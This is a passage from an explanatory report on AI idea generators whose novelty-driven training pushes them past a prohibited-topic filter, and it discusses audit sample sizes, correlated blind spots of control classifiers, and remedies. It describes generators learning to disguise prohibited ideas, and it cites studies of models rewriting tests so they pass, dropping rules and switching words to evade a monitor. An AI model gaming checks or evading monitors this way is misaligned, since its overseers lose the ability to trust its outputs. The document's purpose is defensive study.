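|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | As expected or lower | Falls | Falls | Real avoidance |
| Steady | As expected | Steady | Similar to the share among all passing ideas | Plain contamination |
| Steady | As expected | Steady | Higher than among all passing ideas | Amplification by ranking |
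| Steady or rises | Above expected | Rises | Usually rises | Learned evasion |
| Steady or rises | As expected | Rises | Usually rises | Learned evasion in a blind spot that the control shares |
| Any | Above expected | Steady | Steady | False alarms by the control |

A system may show several patterns at once. A generator can abandon casino games and learn to disguise prize draws in the same run, so experts should also record which kind of gambling each violation involves. To interpret the two rows on learned evasion, they need the comparison with a second copy, because training on novelty alone can increase the number of ideas the filter misses.

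### How many ideas experts have to read

Suppose the company wants to show that fewer than 0.1% of passing ideas are violations. If the true rate is $p$, the probability that $n$ independent, randomly chosen ideas include no violation is $(1-p)^n$. For 95% confidence, this probability must be at most 5% when $p$ is 0.1%:

$$(1-0.001)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}995.$$

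The experts therefore have to read about 3,000 ideas that passed the filter and find no violation, which takes 250 hours at five minutes per idea. If they find one violation, they need a sample of about 4,700 to support the same claim, and if they find two, about 6,300.

A generator that meets the standard can still easily fail this audit. If its true violation rate is 0.05%, half the limit, a sample of 3,000 will contain at least one violation 78% of the time. The company's original generator, at 0.10%, would almost certainly fail.

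Detecting a change takes even more reading. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, at the usual 5% significance level, experts would need to read about 23,500 ideas from before training and another 23,500 from after. Detecting a rise from 0.1% to 1% takes only about 1,100 from each. Expert review can therefore reveal a generator that has learned to evade the filter on a large scale, but it will usually miss a small shift.

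Experts can find violations faster by starting with the ideas the control classifier rates as most likely to be violations, but this doesn't reduce the sample they need for a guarantee. If the control flags 1,000 of 100,000 passing ideas, experts can read all 1,000, but they still need to sample about 3,000 of the other 99,000 to show that the violation rate among those is below 0.1%.

Several things can make the figure of 3,000 too low:

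- Experts miss some violations. If they recognise 80% of them, the sample has to grow to about 3,750. The company can estimate this share by mixing known gambling products into the review, though experts may find these easier to spot than the generator's own disguises.
- Ideas from one archive often descend from a few ancestors. In the extreme case where 3,000 ideas come from 30 families, each entirely gambling or entirely allowed, finding no violation only shows that fewer than about 10% of families are gambling.
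- The result applies to one version of the generator and to the ideas that the experts sampled from. Further training calls for a new sample, and so does the ranked shortlist.

### Why a control can share the filter's blind spots

If the company splits its labelled proposals at random and trains a control on the half that the filter didn't use, both halves will contain mostly casino games and betting apps. Both classifiers may learn to rely on casino vocabulary, in which case both will pass the savings club. They would agree closely before the generator is trained, as Langevin and colleagues recommend, and would still agree after it had learned to propose only savings clubs.

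Suppose the filter misses 100 gambling ideas, and the control normally catches 80% of gambling ideas. If the two make independent errors, the control flags about 80 of the 100. If the control catches only 10% of what the filter misses, it flags 10, and the company may conclude that few gambling ideas get past the filter. The company can't tell from the control's overall accuracy which case applies, so it has to test the control on ideas the filter is known to have missed.

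*Controllable Molecular Generative Foundation Models* (2026) tested whether its results depended on one predictor by rescoring the same generated molecules with other types of predictor. The ranking of the competing generators stayed much the same, and the paper concluded that no single predictor was driving it. But all the predictors were trained on the same data, so they could have overrated the same molecules. The ranking could also stay the same if every generator's scores were too high.

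Using a different language model as the control is of limited help because the two models may make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tend to do so, especially if they are accurate or share a developer or base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. Even a different type of judge may not be independent. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised decision model, although some of these errors may reflect disagreement among the human raters.

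Adding more judges can create false confidence when the judges share errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compared pairs of AI systems using panels of language models. In up to 28% of comparisons, treating every vote as independent produced a significant difference that disappeared once the analysis allowed for shared errors. Panels that mixed leading commercial models with openly available ones gave the most independent information, so a varied panel is still useful.

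A control is more informative if different people label its training examples using the written definition, and if those examples include gambling products that don't mention casinos. It also helps if the control classifies a list of what customers would do and receive instead of the original description, because changes in wording then have less effect.

Shared rules can cause the same trouble as shared data. *Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator* (2026) describes a generator whose reward for stable crystals was unreliable where there were few known materials for comparison. When the researchers stopped rewarding or punishing crystals in those areas, the generator drifted into them and produced structures made of a single element. The evaluation rules of two other crystal generators would also have accepted these structures. The researchers penalised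 the structures and kept a separate check, a physics calculation of each crystal's energy, that was never part of any reward. A company has no such calculation for gambling, so its closest equivalent is a person who reads the idea and works out whether customers would be paying for a chance at a prize.

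## What reduces the pressure, and what does it cost?

A prohibited idea can reach the shortlist because the filter missed it, because the ranking moved it up, or because training made the generator write more ideas like it. Few remedies help with all three, so a company that picks one for the wrong problem may see no change. Most remedies also make the ideas somewhat less novel.

### Selecting less strongly

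Ranking by novelty amplifies missed ideas by concentrating on a small part of what passes the filter. Wachi and colleagues measure this concentration with a coverage coefficient. Let $p(y)$ be the probability of drawing idea $y$ at random from the passing ideas, and $\pi(y)$ the probability that the system returns it. Then

$$C = \sum_y \frac{\pi(y)^2}{p(y)}.$$

The coefficient is 1 if the system picks at random from all passing ideas, and 10 if it picks at random from the top tenth. With $\kappa$ for contamination, they prove that

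$$\bigl|P(\text{the system returns a missed idea}) - \kappa\bigr| \le \sqrt{(C-1)\,\kappa(1-\kappa)}.$$

The proof treats $\pi(y)/p(y)$ as a weight on each idea. These weights average 1 and have a variance of $C-1$, and the label "missed" has a variance of $\kappa(1-\kappa)$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the weights can't shift the share of missed ideas by more than the product of the two standard deviations.

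The bound doesn't depend on how many ideas are generated. For the gambling filter, with a contamination of 0.10%, a random pick from the most novel tenth is a prohibited idea the filter missed at most 9.7% of the time. Simple counting gives a tighter limit of 1.03%, because picking this way makes no idea more than ten times as likely to be chosen. If prohibited ideas average two standard deviations more novel than allowed ones, the share would be about 0.8%, compared with 30% when the company keeps only the most novel idea from each batch of 10,000. But the typical winner would also be less novel, at about 1.75 standard deviations above average instead of nearly 4.

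Wachi and colleagues also built a sampler that keeps the coefficient low. It cuts off extreme scores at fixed limits and gives an idea with score $r$ the weight $\max(0, (r-\lambda)/\gamma)$. The value of $\lambda$ is set so that the weights average 1, and a larger $\gamma$ makes the selection weaker. If four ideas score 1, 2, 3 and 4, the sampler at $\gamma = 2$ picks them with probabilities of 6%, 19%, 31% and 44%. At $\gamma = 0.25$, it always picks the top one.

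In the simulation, plain ranking of large batches returned almost only unsafe outputs. The sampler at $\gamma = 1$ returned unsafe outputs between 1.5% and 2.4% of the time at every batch size, and the average true value of its outputs stayed near its starting level. Stronger selection weakened this protection, raising the unsafe share to 4.2% at $\gamma = 0.1$ and 15% at $\gamma = 0.02$.

The results with real language models were mixed. With the Beaver reward model, which favoured unsafe responses, the sampler's rate of unsafe responses was closer to that of a random choice than plain ranking's was. With Skywork, which favoured safe responses, plain ranking did better, returning unsafe responses 6.8% of the time compared with 8.7% for the sampler. Weaker selection limits both the harm from a bad score and the benefit from a good one, and it does not remove the contamination.

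### Scoring what the idea proposes

One way to keep new wording from raising a score is to standardise the wording before scoring. In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained an idea generator to suit one researcher's taste, which a reward model learned from the researcher's ratings of 2,000 ideas. During training, a separate language model rewrote each new idea in neutral terms, removing promotional wording and unsupported certainty while keeping the scientific content. The reward model then scored the rewrite, so persuasive language alone should not have raised the score.

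To test this step, the team trained a second generator without it. GPT-5.6 Terra, the language model whose preferences both generators had learned, chose the full version's idea in 45 of 76 pairs. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in seven, so this is only weak evidence that the step helps. Removing a judge of the ideas' quality did far more damage, with the full version winning 69 of 76 pairs.

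Putting a neutral rewrite in front of a topic filter extends the idea in TIGER, which has no such filter. A rewriter might turn "a mutual liquidity network with periodic contributions and randomised disbursement" into "people pay in every week, and a random draw gives one of them all the money". A filter trained mainly on casino games could still let this sentence through, so the company would also have to train the filter on rewritten examples.

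The rewriter can fail too. If it leaves out the random draw, it turns a gambling product into a savings product, and the filter is right to pass the rewritten version. Gu and colleagues say that how well rewriting preserves content needs further evaluation. The company could run the filter on both the original and the rewrite and flag an idea if either looks prohibited, but this would cause more false alarms. A generator trained on the filter's verdicts could also learn wording that the rewriter tends to misread, because the rewriter and the filter together form a larger filter that still makes mistakes. Rewriting also takes a lot of compute. TIGER's rewriter has 27 billion parameters, more than three times as many as the generator it checks.

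### Keeping some judgements out of training

Control classifiers and human reviewers become less useful as independent checks when a company uses their findings to improve the system, by an amount that depends on the use. Discarding one bad version of a generator weakens the check only slightly, because it applies little selection. If the company adds the reviewers' labels to the filter's training data, it needs a fresh round of reviews to measure the repaired filter. If it uses the control as a second filter, it blocks more ideas immediately but loses its independent check. Suppose the control catches 80 of the 100 gambling ideas that the first filter misses. Reward training that multiplies the odds of ideas that both miss by 148, as in the earlier example with $\beta = 0.2$, would then raise their share to 3% instead of 13%, but the control would not detect any of that 3%.

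Developers may be able to use a filter's verdicts in training without rewarding the generator for passing the filter. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) add two sets of extra neurons to a model. Ordinary answers update both sets. Answers that a monitor flags update only one set, which the researchers delete after training. A flagged answer keeps its reward, so the model gains nothing by avoiding the flag.

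The researchers tested this on arithmetic puzzles in which the model had to reach a target number and also returned the program that checked its answer. It could cheat by replacing the check with one that always passed, by removing the rule that each number may be used once, or by changing the problem. The monitor detected only the replaced check. When the researchers penalised flagged answers, that form of cheating disappeared, but the share of answers that removed the rule rose from 1.6% before training to about 26%. With routing, all forms of cheating fell to nearly zero after the deletion, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training.

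In a smaller experiment, a model answering questions about colours earned a bonus for using "actually", "exactly", "quite" or "indeed". The monitor detected all of these except "indeed", so penalising flagged answers taught the model to use "indeed" consistently. Across six small environments of this kind, screening out flagged answers had about the same effect as penalising them, and routing worked better than either.

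Ward and colleagues tested routing under favourable conditions, choosing tasks on which penalties were known to fail and monitors with simple blind spots. Routing often reduced performance on the intended task. It can also fail if what the deleted neurons learned from flagged cases doesn't extend to unflagged ones. For the company, that would mean the neurons learned about casinos but not about paid draws. The model must also keep producing flagged answers during training, which is acceptable for gambling products but not for subjects on which the ideas themselves are dangerous.

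### Retraining the filter on what it missed

The most direct fix is to label the missed ideas and retrain the filter. Suppose this raises the gambling filter's catch rate from 95% to 99%, but also raises the share of allowed ideas that it wrongly flags from 1% to 3%. Out of 100,000 ideas, the retrained filter misses 20 instead of 100 and wrongly flags 2,940 instead of 980. Under the earlier assumption about novelty, missed ideas fall from 43% to 13% of those scoring above 4.

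For each additional gambling idea it catches, the filter also blocks about 25 allowed ones. The new training examples are savings clubs, so the extra false alarms will mostly be savings products, including those in which members take turns. In a scientific system, the equivalent false alarms would be legitimate research close to the restricted subject, such as work on defences against it.

Making the existing filter stricter has a similar drawback. Wachi and colleagues give worst-case guarantees for a filter that passes outputs with a safety score of at least $b$. For a given average error, the upper limit on how often the generator produces a missed output is proportional to $1/b^2$, and the upper limit on the value lost through false alarms is proportional to $1/(1-b)$. Raising $b$ from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the first limit by a factor of about 3 and raises the second by a factor of 5.

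Reviewing flagged items can recover some of what a strict rule discards. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used a keyword list to remove documents on a restricted subject from a language model's training data. For the last stage of training, the list alone removed 9.36% of documents. When a classifier reviewed the documents the list had flagged, the share removed fell to 4.96%.

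Retraining the filter changes which disguises work, but a generator that keeps training against it is still rewarded for finding one. In the arithmetic puzzles, stopping one form of cheating led the model to another that had been rare. Retraining therefore works best when nobody trains the generator on the filter's verdicts, because the ideas the filter misses then don't shift in response. If the generator is trained on those verdicts, the company has to budget for repeated rounds of review.

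### Acting before the ideas exist

A company can also reduce the number of prohibited ideas that reach the filter by narrowing its request. If asking for "savings products with a fixed return" lowers the share of gambling ideas from 2% to 0.2%, contamination falls from 0.10% to 0.01% with the same filter. Among ideas with a novelty above 4, the share that are prohibited ideas the filter missed falls from 43% to 7%. However, the company loses every good idea that only the broader request would have produced.

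Developers can also intervene earlier, by removing a subject from the text a model learns from. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic removed harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They report that this reduced accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33% relative to the level of random guessing, while useful capabilities stayed intact. O'Brien and colleagues excluded documents on weapons-related biology when training 6.9-billion-parameter models and saw no loss of unrelated abilities. Their filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

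In a test especially relevant to a generator that will undergo more training, they continued training the models on ordinary Wikipedia text. This quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of a subject, but models that had never learned the subject did not pick it up. Novelty training is therefore unlikely to give such models the missing knowledge by accident.

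More precise filtering can help. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and word fragments from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. On medical text, their largest model (1.8 billion parameters) performed like an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less computing. When they removed whole documents instead, the factor was about 30. The more precise method slightly reduced the model's knowledge of biology, the neighbouring field, and didn't affect its knowledge of more distant fields.

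Someone who has the model and the missing data can undo the removal. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, filtered viral proteins out of the training data for models of protein sequences. The effect was selective and grew with model size, but further training on the removed data reversed it for less than $80. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, made reversal harder by adding training steps that worsened the model on the unwanted subject. Their billion-parameter model then needed over 20 times as much data to relearn that subject as a model trained with filtering alone. Reversibility matters more if outsiders can retrain the generator than if the company controls it.

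A research system can more easily make up for missing knowledge because it reads papers. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still answer questions on the removed subject when the prompt contained a relevant passage. An idea generator with a search tool can find such passages itself, so its operator would also have to restrict the literature it can retrieve.

The method also doesn't suit every restriction. Designing a savings club with a prize draw takes no specialist knowledge, so any model that knows about savings and lotteries can combine them. Removing both subjects would make the generator useless for its purpose.

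Data filtering requires training a model from scratch, so few operators can use it. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, says in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that little such research is done publicly because it is slow and expensive. A developer that wants several versions of a model, such as one for vetted scientists and one for everyone else, needs a separate training run for each. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a method that nearly matches those results with a single run by storing knowledge of restricted subjects in parts of the model that the developer can remove. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) also uses removable parts, and reports that they absorb much of what the model learns from documents that the labelling missed.

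These techniques also carry a political risk. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) argues that they can suppress viewpoints or information about historical events, though for now only organisations with large resources can use them this way.

### Teaching the generator to decline

A generator that recognised gambling and refused to propose it would depend less on an outside filter. It would need some knowledge of gambling to do this, but Rathi and Radford found that a model can still learn to refuse a subject after some kinds of data filtering. They trained their models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained without medical words refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in other refusals. The model trained without medical documents learned the distinction badly and refused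 ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

Rathi and Radford suggest that the first of these models learned to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. That is enough to refuse a whole subject, but not to make finer distinctions. Models trained on filtered data were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease. A company that wants ideas for apps that block betting sites, but not for betting apps, therefore needs a generator trained on a good deal of material about gambling.

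Some evidence suggests that a trained disposition can hold under pressure. Ward and colleagues applied routing to a 32-billion-parameter model trained on recorded coding sessions. Half of the sessions involved cheating, and the labels covered only a fifth of that cheating. When they explicitly told the model to cheat on 99 new tasks, it cheated on none. A model trained only on the honest sessions cheated on about 30%. This was a single training run, and the researchers note that ignoring a user's instructions may itself be undesirable.

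The generator also has to keep refusing when it should after the novelty training. If a refusal earns 1 point less than an allowed idea, the odds of refusing fall by a factor of about 150 under the formula for reward training with $\beta = 0.2$. The company could reward correct refusals, but it would need a filter to decide which refusals were correct, and the generator could then learn that filter's errors. Instead, the company could finish the novelty training first, then train the generator to refuse and test whether it has become less original.

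The tests on health questions also differ from an idea generator's task because they used direct questions about a forbidden subject. An idea generator usually gets a harmless request, so it would have to notice that its own answer had come to involve gambling. Built-in refusal is most useful as an addition to a filter that reads the finished idea.

### Changing what counts as novel

Ranking by novelty would not favour ideas the filter missed if they gained nothing from being far from known work. Reducing that gain without removing it may achieve little. In the simulation by Wachi and colleagues, an unsafe output still scored highest in 70% of batches of 8,192 after the standard deviation of the noise in unsafe outputs' scores was cut from 1.0 to 0.6.

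A simple option is to cap the reward for novelty, as TIGER does. A judge rates each idea's novelty from 0 to 4, and the training program deducts up to 1 point for a low rating. An idea rated 4 loses nothing, so it can't gain by being stranger. In the gambling example, the company could treat all ideas above a novelty of 2 as equally novel and choose among them at random. Missed ideas would then make up 2.2% of the choices however many ideas it generated, and 100,000 ideas would still leave about 2,200 allowed ones to choose from. However, an exceptional idea would be no more likely to be chosen than a merely unusual one. TIGER doesn't show how well the cap works on its own, because the team never removed it separately from the other quality checks.

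The distance term in Artiles and colleagues' ranking is unavailability, which the operator can cap or give less weight. In the earlier example at $\beta = 0.7$, the missed idea beat the allowed one by 0.46. If both reached a cap on unavailability, the allowed idea would win by 0.24 on coherence. Removing the term would lose some discoveries, because the ranking recovered more new combinations in the test on papers from 2025 when the term had a moderate weight.

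An operator can also fill the gap that the filter leaves in the archive by storing flagged ideas to measure distance, but never using them as examples in prompts. In the earlier example with ideas along a line, this halved the novelty of an idea the filter missed. For the same reason, an operator who removes a subject from the generator's training data should keep it in the literature used for the novelty score. Otherwise, anything the generator proposes on that subject will look newer than it is.

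Once this repair puts flagged casino games in the archive, it has a side effect: the generator can raise a gambling idea's score just by using different vocabulary, which increases the idea's measured distance from those games. Measuring distance between neutral rewrites of the ideas would reduce the benefit of new words, provided that the rewriter keeps the details that matter. There seems to be no published test of the two methods together.

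### Which remedy helps with which problem

| Remedy | Contamination | Amplification | Learned evasion | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select less strongly | No change | Limits it | Little direct effect | Less novel winners |
| Rewrite ideas neutrally before scoring | May lower it | Reduces the part due to wording | Makes rewording less useful | An extra model call per idea, and lost details |
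| Keep a control and reviewers out of training | Measures it | Measures it | Measures it | Expert time, and findings that training can't use |
| Route flagged ideas into removable neurons | May lower it | No direct effect | Prevented it in small tests | Some performance, and prohibited ideas during training |
| Retrain the filter on missed ideas | Lowers it | Fewer missed ideas to amplify | Helps until new disguises appear | False alarms on neighbouring work |
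| Restrict goals, literature or training data | Lowers it | Fewer missed ideas to amplify | Leaves less to disguise | Lost breadth, and sometimes a new model |
| Train the generator to decline | Lowers it if refusal survives later training | Fewer missed ideas to amplify | Helps if refusal doesn't depend on the same filter | Refusal of allowed ideas |
| Change the novelty reward | No direct effect | Reduces or removes it | Weakens the incentive | Fewer of the most unusual ideas |
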